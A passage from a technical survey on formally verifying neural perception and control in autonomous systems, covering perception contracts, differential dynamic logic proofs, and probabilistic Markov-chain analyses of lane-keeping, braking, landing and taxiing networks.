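A network that always outputs zero satisfies it, because the car then stops immediately. To rule this out, we could require the car to stop within 5 metres of the obstacle. The car must then not brake while it is more than 15 metres away, which adds the condition that the estimate exceeds 13 whenever d > 15. At a true distance of 100 metres, the estimate may still be 80 metres too low.

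### Conformance and safety

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turn this reasoning into a general theory. They start with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect, and an invariant that proves it is safe. An invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and that the system never leaves. For the braking car, the invariant can be d > v²/10, which means the car always has room to stop.

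An estimate is acceptable if the controller's response to it keeps the system inside the invariant, however wrong the estimate is. A perception contract is a condition on the true value and the estimate that admits only acceptable estimates. The proof has two parts:

- Safety: from any state in the invariant, every estimate that the contract permits leads to another state in the invariant.
- Conformance: in every state the system can reach, the real camera and network produce an estimate that the contract permits.

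The conformance and safety conditions together imply, by induction, that the system is safe. The system starts inside the invariant. At each step, conformance ensures that the estimate satisfies the contract, and safety then keeps the next state inside the invariant. The theorem also assumes that the model of the vehicle covers everything the real vehicle can do, so a wet road can invalidate the result even if the network is accurate.

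The invariant has to allow for perception error. One natural invariant for a lane-keeping car is that it never moves away from the centre line, which is easy to satisfy with perfect perception. But if the car is two centimetres right of the centre and the network places it one centimetre left, the controller steers right and breaks the invariant, although the car is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues therefore relax the invariant near the centre line.

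A contract doesn't have to use any data about the network. Păsăreanu and others derive the weakest sufficient condition from the system's requirement alone, an approach that Li, Yang and colleagues compare with their own in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). The braking condition for distances between 10 and 11 metres is an example of such a condition. For more complicated vehicles, the weakest condition may be too complex to write down, so most methods below also use sample images to find a simpler one.

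### Abstractions for a lane-keeping car

Hsieh and colleagues published an early version in 2021. They wanted an abstraction M that is safe, precise and simple enough for a person to understand. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, revised the method so that one M covers all light and road conditions. It works as follows:

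1. Divide the states into cells.
2. In each cell, run the network on labelled images and fit a linear function from the true value to the average estimate. This function gives the centre of the permitted set, so M allows for a network that is consistently wrong in one direction.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the unsafe estimate nearest to the centre, taking the worst state in the cell. The radius of the permitted set is slightly less than this distance.

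For the braking car, estimates above 13 metres are unsafe in the cell with distances from 10 to 11 metres. If the network has no average error, the worst state in this cell is at 11 metres, so the radius is just under 2 metres.

Once the centre is fixed, the safety requirement alone determines the radius. The resulting abstraction is therefore safe even for a bad network, but few of that network's estimates will fall inside it. The abstraction's precision is the share of estimates that fall inside it. Hsieh and colleagues also insert M into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model and check the combined program with CBMC, one of the software verifiers described earlier. This check covers differences between the formulas and the program.

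Their main example is an electric vehicle in the Gazebo simulator, driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a convolutional lane-detection network, takes 512 by 256 pixel images, and further code turns its output into a distance from the lane's centre and a heading error. The cells cover distances of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees. Computing the abstraction took 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

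With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90 per cent in several. It was near zero around the lane centre, because the invariant did not allow the combined distance and heading error to grow at all. This problem disappeared with a looser invariant, which only kept the error below a fixed limit. Precision remained low in states where the car is near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, which Hsieh and colleagues regard as truly unsafe. A second study, of a robot driving between rows of crops, showed the same pattern.

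Even 90 per cent precision is far from conformance. The controller acts ten times a second, so on average one estimate per second would fall outside the set that the proof covers. Hsieh and colleagues warn against interpreting precision as the probability that the whole system is safe.

### Contracts as decision trees

A ball around an average is a crude description of the acceptable estimates. Astorga and colleagues instead use decision trees, which they build in a loop. A learning program produces a tree that admits all the acceptable estimates from the training images. A solver then searches for an unacceptable estimate that the tree also admits. If it finds one, the learning program uses it as a counterexample to produce a new tree.

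One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing slightly towards it. Let p be the error in position and q the error in heading, with signs chosen so that positive errors weaken the steering towards the centre. If p + q is less than 0.163, the contract requires q to be less than 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). This branch has no lower limit on either error, because steering too strongly towards the centre is harmless here. A second branch covers larger values of p + q. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such conditions by hand.

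They used 24,144 simulated images of the same vehicle and divided the states into 40 regions. With the relaxed invariant, every training estimate was acceptable in 30 regions, and the other ten contained at least one unacceptable estimate. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the program found a contract for all 40. At a fixed speed, they compared trees with the earlier abstractions:

| | Abstractions | Decision trees |
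|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 94 s |
| Acceptable training estimates admitted, 30 safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Acceptable training estimates admitted, 10 unsafe regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

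The trees describe the acceptable estimates much better, but the last two rows do not measure conformance. If the network produces a dangerous estimate and the contract rejects it, the contract has classified it correctly, but the car is still in danger. Some of the safety proofs are also incomplete. When the solver returned only false counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract as safe, although they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

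### Landing in suitable light

Li and colleagues instead choose the size of the permitted set so that it contains a given share of the sampled estimates, then look for conditions in which a set of that size is safe. In their example, an aircraft starts 2,300 metres from the touchdown point and descends at 3 degrees. The perception system computes the aircraft's position from runway keypoints that a network detects. To land safely, the aircraft must stay within a series of successively smaller boxes.

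The conditions are the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. The program learns a contract for the full range and computes the reachable set with Verse, the tool for multi-vehicle scenarios described earlier. If part of that set lies outside the boxes, the program splits the starting states, removes light conditions in which the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract. After 12 rounds, it found a contract that kept the reachable set inside the boxes. This contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates, and the target was 90 per cent of all estimates.

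The light conditions it removed were not all extreme. At nearly normal brightness, certain sun angles produced so much glare that the network could not find the runway keypoints. In dimmer surroundings, the same sun angles helped. Simulations with the real perception code agreed with the analysis, both for the aircraft and for a racing drone whose position estimates come from a different vision algorithm:

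| | Share of samples in contract | Safe runs, permitted conditions | Safe runs, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Drone | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

These runs are evidence for the choice of conditions, but they do not confirm the proof, because its premise is false for both systems. More than a quarter of the drone's sampled estimates violate its contract. One of the 30 landings also left the computed reachable set, which would be impossible if the network conformed. The runs are also few, and a system that fails in one landing out of 20 would still complete 30 in a row about a fifth of the time.

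Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the method from safety to convergence on a path. An operating design domain is the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. They look for conditions in which the aircraft's deviation shrinks until it is within about 3.6 metres of its reference path, and check the mathematical requirement for this with CROWN. They found suitable conditions both for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

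### Correcting estimates on the road

A running vehicle has no access to its true state, so it cannot check a contract directly. It can, however, use the contract to compute which states could have produced the current estimate. If the braking car's error is at most 2 metres and the estimate is 14 metres, the true distance is between 12 and 16 metres. The controller can then act on the most dangerous of these, 12 metres. This is the same as subtracting 2 metres from every estimate, so a threshold of D = 11 is enough. The car brakes on exactly the same images as it would with D = 13 and no correction.

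*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses a related idea, mapping each estimate to a bound on its error that the controller can take into account. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the correction to a cruise-control system that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. They prove that the corrected system is safe if the set of possible states always contains the true one. To compute the set, they trained a network with random weights on about 5,000 examples. Running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives a range of possible states.

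They tested three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, 54 scenarios in all. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With the real networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception. In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the computed set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases.

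One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures, while another was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios. All three controllers used the same perception networks and the same correction, so the consequences of a wrong estimate depended heavily on the controller.

### The condition nobody has proved

These arguments prove mathematically that the vehicle is safe if the network conforms to the contract, but the evidence that it conforms comes only from samples. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove conformance, because no formal definition connects images to true states.

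Statistics can bound the share of estimates that conform, as a later section explains, but only for images drawn in the same way as the samples. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. An average can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of image, as with the missed right bends earlier. A braking network that conforms on 99 per cent of all images may still overestimate the distance to every white lorry by 5 metres, causing the car to hit every one it approaches.

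One way to extend an error bound from sampled states to all states is to assume that the error changes smoothly. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* does this for vehicles with linear dynamics, combining smoothness assumptions with dense sampling. Suppose the braking network's error changes by at most 0.5 metres for each metre travelled, and tests every 20 centimetres show errors of at most 1.9 metres. Every distance is within 10 centimetres of a tested one, so the error is at most 1.95 metres everywhere. This bound covers only the conditions of the tests, and the smoothness assumption still needs justification.

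One could also prove conformance for a camera model. The previous section certified an error bound for a camera looking at a known sign, so the network would satisfy a contract that permits errors of that size. The system-level proof would then depend on the camera model instead of on samples.

### When the contract fails

A violation doesn't always cause an accident, because a contract may reject estimates that are harmless in the current state. For the braking car, the damage depends on the pattern of errors. If the estimate is too high at the last image where the car could still stop, the brake comes on at the next image, with 9 to 10 metres left. The car then hits the obstacle at no more than 3.2 m/s. After five such errors in a row, it can hit the obstacle at up to 7.1 m/s. A conformance percentage alone cannot distinguish isolated errors from long runs of them.

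If the network fails throughout a region, the engineer first has to find out why. Near the lane centre, the invariant was at fault, and relaxing it solved the problem. At the edge of the lane, with the car pointing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove the car off the road. Astorga and colleagues state that the vehicle is not safe with its current network. Contracts for the ten unsafe regions don't make it safe, because the network violates them.

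A car that starts where the network conforms may drive into such a region, so the proof for its starting region must show that this cannot happen. Otherwise the engineer has to improve the network, add another sensor, or restrict the conditions of use, as Li and colleagues do for lighting. A restriction only helps if the vehicle can tell when the conditions no longer hold. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that checks before deployment are often not enough and recommends monitors that detect faults during operation.

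### Why accept a conditional proof?

Supporters of contracts think a complete proof from pixels is unlikely. Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that vision networks can have billions of parameters, lack formal specifications and are sensitive to small changes in the surroundings. A contract avoids the first two problems because it needs only the network's inputs and outputs and is stated in metres and degrees. It can also cover a whole perception system, including the conventional code that turns lane markings or keypoints into a position.

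Contracts also require less of the network. In Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, the roboticist Luca Carlone says, "You don't need perfect perception." In the braking car example, an error of 80 metres can be harmless at one distance, while an error of 2.1 metres can be fatal at another. A proof that the network is robust to small pixel changes would not reveal this difference.

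If engineers retrain the braking network, the calculation that permits 2 metres of error remains valid, and they only have to repeat the conformance tests. They would have to redo a proof that included the network's weights.

Finally, a contract makes test drives more informative. In one of Astorga and colleagues' simulations, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but the network detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. At low speed the resulting steering did not break the invariant, so a test that checked only the car's movement would have passed. The estimate still violated the contract, because the contract covers every speed in the model. The check takes about 0.003 seconds, but it requires the car's true position, so it works only in a simulator or on a test track with additional sensors.

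## Proofs without a time limit in differential dynamic logic

The previous section showed by hand that the braking car is safe if D ≥ 11 + ε. Bounded-time reachability tools can confirm such a result only for particular values of the constants and a limited period. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, lets engineers prove it for drives of any length and for all values at once. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

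### The braking car as a program

A dL model is a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. It has seven building blocks:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true |
| x′ = e & Q | Follows the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
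| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. For the braking car, φ is d > 0 and α is this loop:

```
( z := *;  ?(d − ε ≤ z ≤ d + ε);
  if (z ≤ D) a := −B;
  c := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, c′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and c ≤ T }
)*
```

The first line replaces the camera and the network. It picks an arbitrary estimate z, then keeps only the runs in which z is within ε of the true distance d. The second line is the controller, where B is the braking deceleration and "if" abbreviates a choice between two tests. The car starts with a = 0 and v = v₀, and nothing sets a back to zero, so the brake stays on once applied. The last line moves the car for at most T seconds. Because this step can end at any moment before that, the formula also covers the time between images.

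The test in the first line is a perception contract. dL discards every run that fails a test, so the proof assumes the error bound rather than establishing it. A test can also make a safety formula vacuously true. If ε were negative, no estimate could pass, the loop would never complete a round, and the formula would hold even if the car had no brakes.

### The loop invariant

Like the contract proofs in the previous section, this one relies on an invariant. It has two cases:

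- Not braking: v = v₀ and d > D − ε − v₀T
- Braking: d > v²/2B

Suppose that D ≥ v₀²/2B + v₀T + ε. Each round then preserves the invariant:

1. If the car is not braking and the estimate is above D, the true distance is more than D − ε. The car covers at most v₀T before the next image, so more than D − ε − v₀T remains.
2. If the car is not braking and the estimate is at most D, the brake comes on with more than D − ε − v₀T left. By the assumption about D, this is at least v₀²/2B, so the braking condition holds.
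3. While the car brakes, d falls at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/2B falls at the same rate, because v′ = −B. The difference between them stays constant, so d remains larger.

Both conditions imply d > 0, so the car never reaches the obstacle. The third step compares rates of change instead of solving the differential equation, so dL also works for systems whose equations have no closed-form solution. The proof leaves all the constants as symbols, so engineers only have to insert a smaller B to allow for a wet road.

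### Control envelopes

The program above contains one fixed controller. dL models more often contain a control envelope, a set of permitted actions that engineers prove safe before they choose a controller. *CESAR* (2023) gives the example of a train that must stop before the end of its track. The envelope always permits braking, but it permits acceleration only if enough track remains. These conditions are difficult to work out by hand, and the CESAR method computes them automatically. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model for part of this work, drafting a safe strategy as a short list of steps that are later translated into formal constraints.

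### From an envelope to a network

An envelope is a few lines of logic, but a neural controller has thousands of weights, which dL's proof rules were not meant to handle. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects the two with a method called VerSAILLE. A toy example from *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how it works. A car at position p > 0 must keep p positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds.

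1. Engineers prove an envelope safe. Here it is v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0), which permits every velocity that keeps p positive for the next T seconds. The loop invariant is p > 0.
2. A tool called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a monitor formula, which relates the values before and after the controller runs. With v⁺ for the new velocity, the main condition is p + Tv⁺ > 0. If T = 0.5 and p = 2, the controller may choose any velocity above −4.
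3. A network verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network g violates the monitor, which means a p with p > 0 and p + T·g(p) ≤ 0.
4. If there is no such state, the envelope permits everything the network does, and the safety proof carries over to the network.

In the last step, Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network and prove that the loop remains safe when this program replaces the envelope.

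The query in step 3 is an open-loop specification, but it guarantees safety in the closed loop for unlimited time. The earlier thermostat network met its open-loop specification and still let the room get too cold, because that specification left out the interval between readings. A specification derived from a closed-loop proof includes this interval, T. The invariant also matters because it excludes states in which no controller could prevent a crash.

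### Polynomial conditions

Realistic monitors are harder to check than p + Tv⁺ > 0. In Teuber and colleagues' main example, a cruise-control network adjusts the gap p to a car ahead that drives at constant speed. With v for the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the cars get closer, the envelope permits constant speed only if

2B(p + Tv) > v²

The gap T seconds from now must exceed the distance needed for braking. For B = 5, T = 0.1 and v = −10 this gives p > 11, as for the braking car. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the v². The full monitor also combines many such conditions with "and" and "or". Mosaic, the second method in the paper, reduces this problem to linear ones:

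1. It adds linear bounds above and below each polynomial condition, and also keeps the original.
2. It divides the input space into tiles, so that within a tile every linear input condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Each tile becomes one query that covers all its unsafe outputs.
3. An ordinary verifier finds every region of the tile in which the network appears unsafe. The regions are small enough that no ReLU changes sign within one, so the network is a single affine map there.
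4. An SMT solver checks this affine map against the original polynomial condition and discards false alarms.

Suppose the requirement is y ≥ x² for x between 0 and 1. On this interval the line y = x lies on or above the curve, so the verifier checks the stricter condition y ≥ x. A network that outputs 0.4 at x = 0.5 fails this check, but 0.4 is more than 0.5² = 0.25, so the SMT solver finds that this output meets the original requirement.

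Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks. By using tiles, it produced about 19,000 queries for one collision-avoidance network, whereas naively splitting the formula could have produced 39 trillion combinations of conditions.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues tested the method with the program NCubeV. Their larger cruise-control network had four layers of 64 neurons. NCubeV found that the network produced an unsafe action for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and simulations from some of these states ended in crashes. They trained the network further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the unsafe regions. NCubeV then proved the retrained network safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller has to brake. The proof took about two minutes. It assumes a maximum braking deceleration of 100, which is roughly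 ten times what a real car can achieve if the units are metres and seconds.

Teuber and colleagues also ran four bounded-time tools on 0.009 per cent of the same states. Only one produced a safety proof, which covered 0.1 seconds and took almost 12 minutes. The tools came from the 2022 competition, and they ran in configurations that Teuber and colleagues chose. Newer tools do much better on the competition's own cruise-control problem, but they still prove safety for only a few seconds.

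The second test concerned a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The system switches between eight networks depending on its previous advice, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. For intruders in level flight, NCubeV proved two of the networks safe, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one case, the system advises a descent while the pilot is following its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The complete system is therefore unsafe, and even the two verified networks can fail when the intruder is climbing or descending.

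In a third test, a network steered an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but NCubeV found that the network could act unsafely in large parts of the input space. The failures required sequences of gusts that random simulation almost never produced.

### A neural car on a simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a published case study in which a network keeps a car from hitting others in a single lane. Their envelope allows the other car to accelerate and brake freely within its physical limits. The network's car may brake less strongly than the other car, and its reaction time may vary up to T.

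The main condition for following another car compares where the two would stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the rear car can rely on a deceleration of only 4 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². They need 50 and 25 metres to stop, so the rear car must stay at least 25 metres behind, plus an allowance for its reaction time. KeYmaera X checked that cars that obey these rules never collide.

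The networks did not follow them. Those supplied with the case study lacked the actions described in its specification, because their "brake" command only lowered a target speed and could make a slow car accelerate. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with direct control of the brakes. NCubeV found many unsafe regions, and simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. The crashes were partly due to the simulator, in which cars seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn from such events.

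A second, smaller network had two layers of 16 neurons and was trained in traffic where emergency braking was common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions again produced thousands of crashes. Neither network passed verification, so the safety proof applies only to the envelope.

The monitor formula was still useful while the car was driving. One program replaced every action that violated the formula with a safe one, and another chose the network's highest-ranked action among those the formula allowed. In 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard, the first network crashed 996 times on its own and never with either program.

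Some simulated cars crashed while braking as hard as possible, which the proof rules out. The simulator advances in coarse time steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues call such discrepancies the model-to-simulation gap. They side with their model here because it follows the written specification, but acknowledge that the model is not always right.

### Errors in sensing, control and arithmetic

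VerSAILLE assumes that the network reads the exact state and computes in exact arithmetic, and that its commands are carried out exactly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) allows bounded errors in all three. It describes the system as a game between Demon, who chooses the control actions, and Angel, who chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. An envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe by choosing permitted actions.

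Some proved envelopes fail this test. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall can only move towards the wall, at any speed v with Tv ≤ p. This envelope is safe in exact arithmetic, but at p = 0 the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest error pushes the robot into the wall. Stopping earlier does not help, because repeated small errors can still carry the robot into the wall unless it can reverse.

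One working controller computes the velocity v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), with T = 1. If the robot is touching the wall and its sensor reports a distance of 0.25, the controller outputs about −0.256. Even if the actual velocity is 0.25 higher than this, the robot still moves away from the wall, at a speed of about 0.006. The researchers proved that this controller tolerates errors of 0.25 in both sensing and velocity at every distance up to 100.

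The cruise-control envelope was not robust either, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. After revising it, they proved the 256-neuron network safe with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. Another tool then generated fixed-point code whose rounding error stays within the bound, so the safety guarantee also covers the program that runs.

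For a perception network, the sensing error matters most. The model represents it as in the braking program, with an arbitrary value followed by a test that limits it. Of these examples, only the robot has a sensing error, and its controller is a formula rather than a network. The proofs for cruise control and collision avoidance cover only errors in the output.

### Joining the two proofs

VerSAILLE combines a proof in KeYmaera X with a result from NCubeV, and no program checks that the two fit together. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, criticise this and extend Vehicle, the specification language described earlier, to connect both sides. If ψ is the network's specification and Φ the safety property of the whole system, the proof has two parts:

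- The network N satisfies ψ.
- For every function f that satisfies ψ, the system with f as its controller satisfies Φ.

A network verifier proves the first part, and a person proves the second in a general-purpose theorem prover, using the same Vehicle file. Vehicle can now export specifications to the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

The researchers used all four to prove that a car never leaves a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. If x is the latest reading and y the one before, the network's steering output must stay within 1.25 of y − 2x whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. Unlike the cruise-control proof, this one covers a neural controller with an imperfect sensor, although the sensor measures position directly.

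The larger example is the antibiotic-dosing network of Sirman and colleagues. It takes a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as input and outputs a dose every 12 hours. The aim is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

After each dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The doses must be far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The amount left from earlier doses can then only fall, so it is enough to require that

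current concentration + peak caused by the new dose ≤ safe limit

The peak is proportional to the dose, so this condition is linear in the network's output and an ordinary verifier can check it. Suppose each unit of the drug raises the concentration by 0.5 at its peak. If the current concentration is 6 and the limit is 10, the network may give at most 8 units. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the condition keeps the patient's concentration below the limit for any number of doses.

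The total in the theorem includes only the doses that the network gives. Any drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose but is not counted, so the limit strictly applies only to patients who start with none. The theorem also does not rule out doses too small to cure the patient. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

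Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the proof. Vehicle also cannot yet pass polynomial conditions to NCubeV, which does not support the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. The cruise-control and collision-avoidance proofs must therefore still be joined by hand.

### What an image network would need

None of the networks in this section takes images:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Result |
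|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Gap and relative speed | 256 | Proved, except at very small gaps |
| Collision avoidance | Relative height, vertical speeds, time to closest approach | 270 each | 2 of 8 proved, for level intruders |
| Highway car, second network | Positions and speeds of up to five cars | 32 | Unsafe |
| Crosswind car | Two position readings | Not stated | Proved |
| Drug dosing | Five facts about the patient | 192 | Proved |

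In theory, VerSAILLE's theorem covers both convolution layers, which are affine, and max pooling, which is piecewise linear. The difficulty is that the monitor formula refers to distances and speeds, while the network's inputs are pixels. Geng and colleagues point out that no interpretable equation connects the two.

One option is to put a camera model in front of the network and have the verifier search for a state inside the invariant whose generated image leads to a forbidden command. But the query has to cover the entire invariant, not only small changes to one image, and NCubeV's running time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The largest network it has verified has 270 ReLUs, whereas a single convolution layer can have 200,000 outputs. The proof would also cover only images that the camera model generates.

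The other option is a perception contract, as in the braking program. The dL proof is then easy, and the network can be of any size. Conformance to the contract must still be proved, and nobody has done this for a real camera.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) left the same question open. It describes a method that links camera images to the symbolic states in a formal model by matching parts of each image to templates, but the method does not ensure that the matching is reliable. The paper suggests starting from properties that the control task requires, for example that objects do not vanish from one image to the next.

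A runtime monitor on a real car does not remove the problem, because it reads the same estimates as the controller. If the network overestimates the distance, the monitor may permit constant speed when the car should already be braking. Correcting the estimates first, as in the previous section, helps only while the assumed error bound holds.

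## Probabilistic guarantees estimated from data

A worst-case perception contract fails as soon as one estimate violates it, and real networks violate theirs regularly. Engineers can instead measure how often the network makes each kind of error, replace the camera and network in the model with a table of those frequencies, and calculate the probability of an accident. This doesn't prove that accidents are impossible, but it works for networks of any size, including ones with known faults.

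### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix counts how often a network gives each answer in each true state. Engineers divide the states into a finite number of cells and collect labelled images from every cell. If C(s, y) is the number of images from state s for which the network reports y, the estimated probability of that report is

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / (number of images from state s)

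The controller's response g(y) and the dynamics f then determine the next state, so the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of α(s, y) over all reports y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′. This model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

Take a lane-keeping car with three states: Centre, Edge and Off road. Suppose engineers test its network on 1,000 images from each of the first two:

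| True state | Reported as Centre | Reported as Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 950 | 50 |
| Edge | 200 | 800 |

The car drives straight on if the network reports Centre and steers inwards if it reports Edge. At the centre, an unnecessary correction takes the car to the edge. At the edge, driving straight on takes it off the road, where it stays. This gives the following chain:

| From | To Centre | To Edge | To Off road |
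|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Off road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A car that starts at the centre can't leave the road at the first image. The probability that it has left is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent after two images, 8.4 per cent after ten and 62 per cent after 100. This probability approaches 100 per cent as the drive gets longer, so it means little unless the length of the drive is stated.

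### TaxiNet

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers, including five convolution layers, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Both the network and its images are much larger than those in the GAN-based taxiing analysis.

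Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's distance from the centre line into five ranges and its heading into three, and tested the network on 11,108 images. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network classifies almost a third of the straight headings as left, and the controller then tends to steer right. With the error probabilities in the published model, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight turns right with probability 0.266. It then drives straight on, instead of turning back, with probability 0.199, and does so again with probability 0.172, which takes it off the taxiway. The probability of this whole sequence is 0.0091. Leaving on the left is far less likely, so the total probability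 of leaving the taxiway within three steering decisions is about 0.9 per cent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that discards suspicious images. They derived its rules, which concern the values of neurons in TaxiNet's last layers, from images the network had misjudged. If an image fails the check, the camera takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row the system stops. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and heading accuracy on these was 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent on all images. With the check, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three decisions falls to about 0.4 per cent.

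These figures are point estimates, calculated as if the measured frequencies were exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals, but could do so for no more than three steering decisions within a two-hour limit.

### Bright and dark scenes

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and straight, the network reported it as centred and pointing left more often (621 images) than it reported it correctly (499).

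The analysis used a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and joined stretches of 20 steps. The table shows the probability of an error, such as leaving the taxiway, within 40 steps. Each probability is calculated for an aircraft that has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight, with the worst case used for the remainder.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of an error |
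|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single chain for all images, as in the earlier study. That chain describes an aircraft for which the light changes at random at every step, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. The resulting figure is ten times the correct one for a bright day and a little over half the correct one for a dark day.

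Nobody knows in advance how the light will change during a run, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule that covers every order of bright and dark stretches. The lane-keeping car shows how it works. Suppose that before some image, the car is on the road and the probability that it is at the edge is at most 0.05. It then leaves the road at this image with a probability of at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If it stays on the road, the probability that it is now at the edge is again at most 0.05, so the same argument applies to the next image. After k images, the probability of having left the road is at most

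1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

For k = 100 this gives 63 per cent, close to the exact 62 per cent. If the car drives through several kinds of light and each kind meets the same two conditions, the bound holds whatever order they come in.

For TaxiNet, the smallest error limit that Watson and colleagues report for both kinds of light is 0.306 per stretch of 20 steps. The bound on the error probability is then 52 per cent after two stretches and 84 per cent after five, which is too high to be useful. For bright stretches alone, a limit of 0.01 works, and the bound after five stretches is 4.9 per cent. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the error probabilities too literally, because their model of the aircraft is very simple, and consider the comparisons more informative. In a second study with a simulated racing car, for example, the error probability was at most 6.9 per cent for four right turns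 and 33.8 per cent for four left turns, so the designer can see what to improve.

### Intervals for the frequencies

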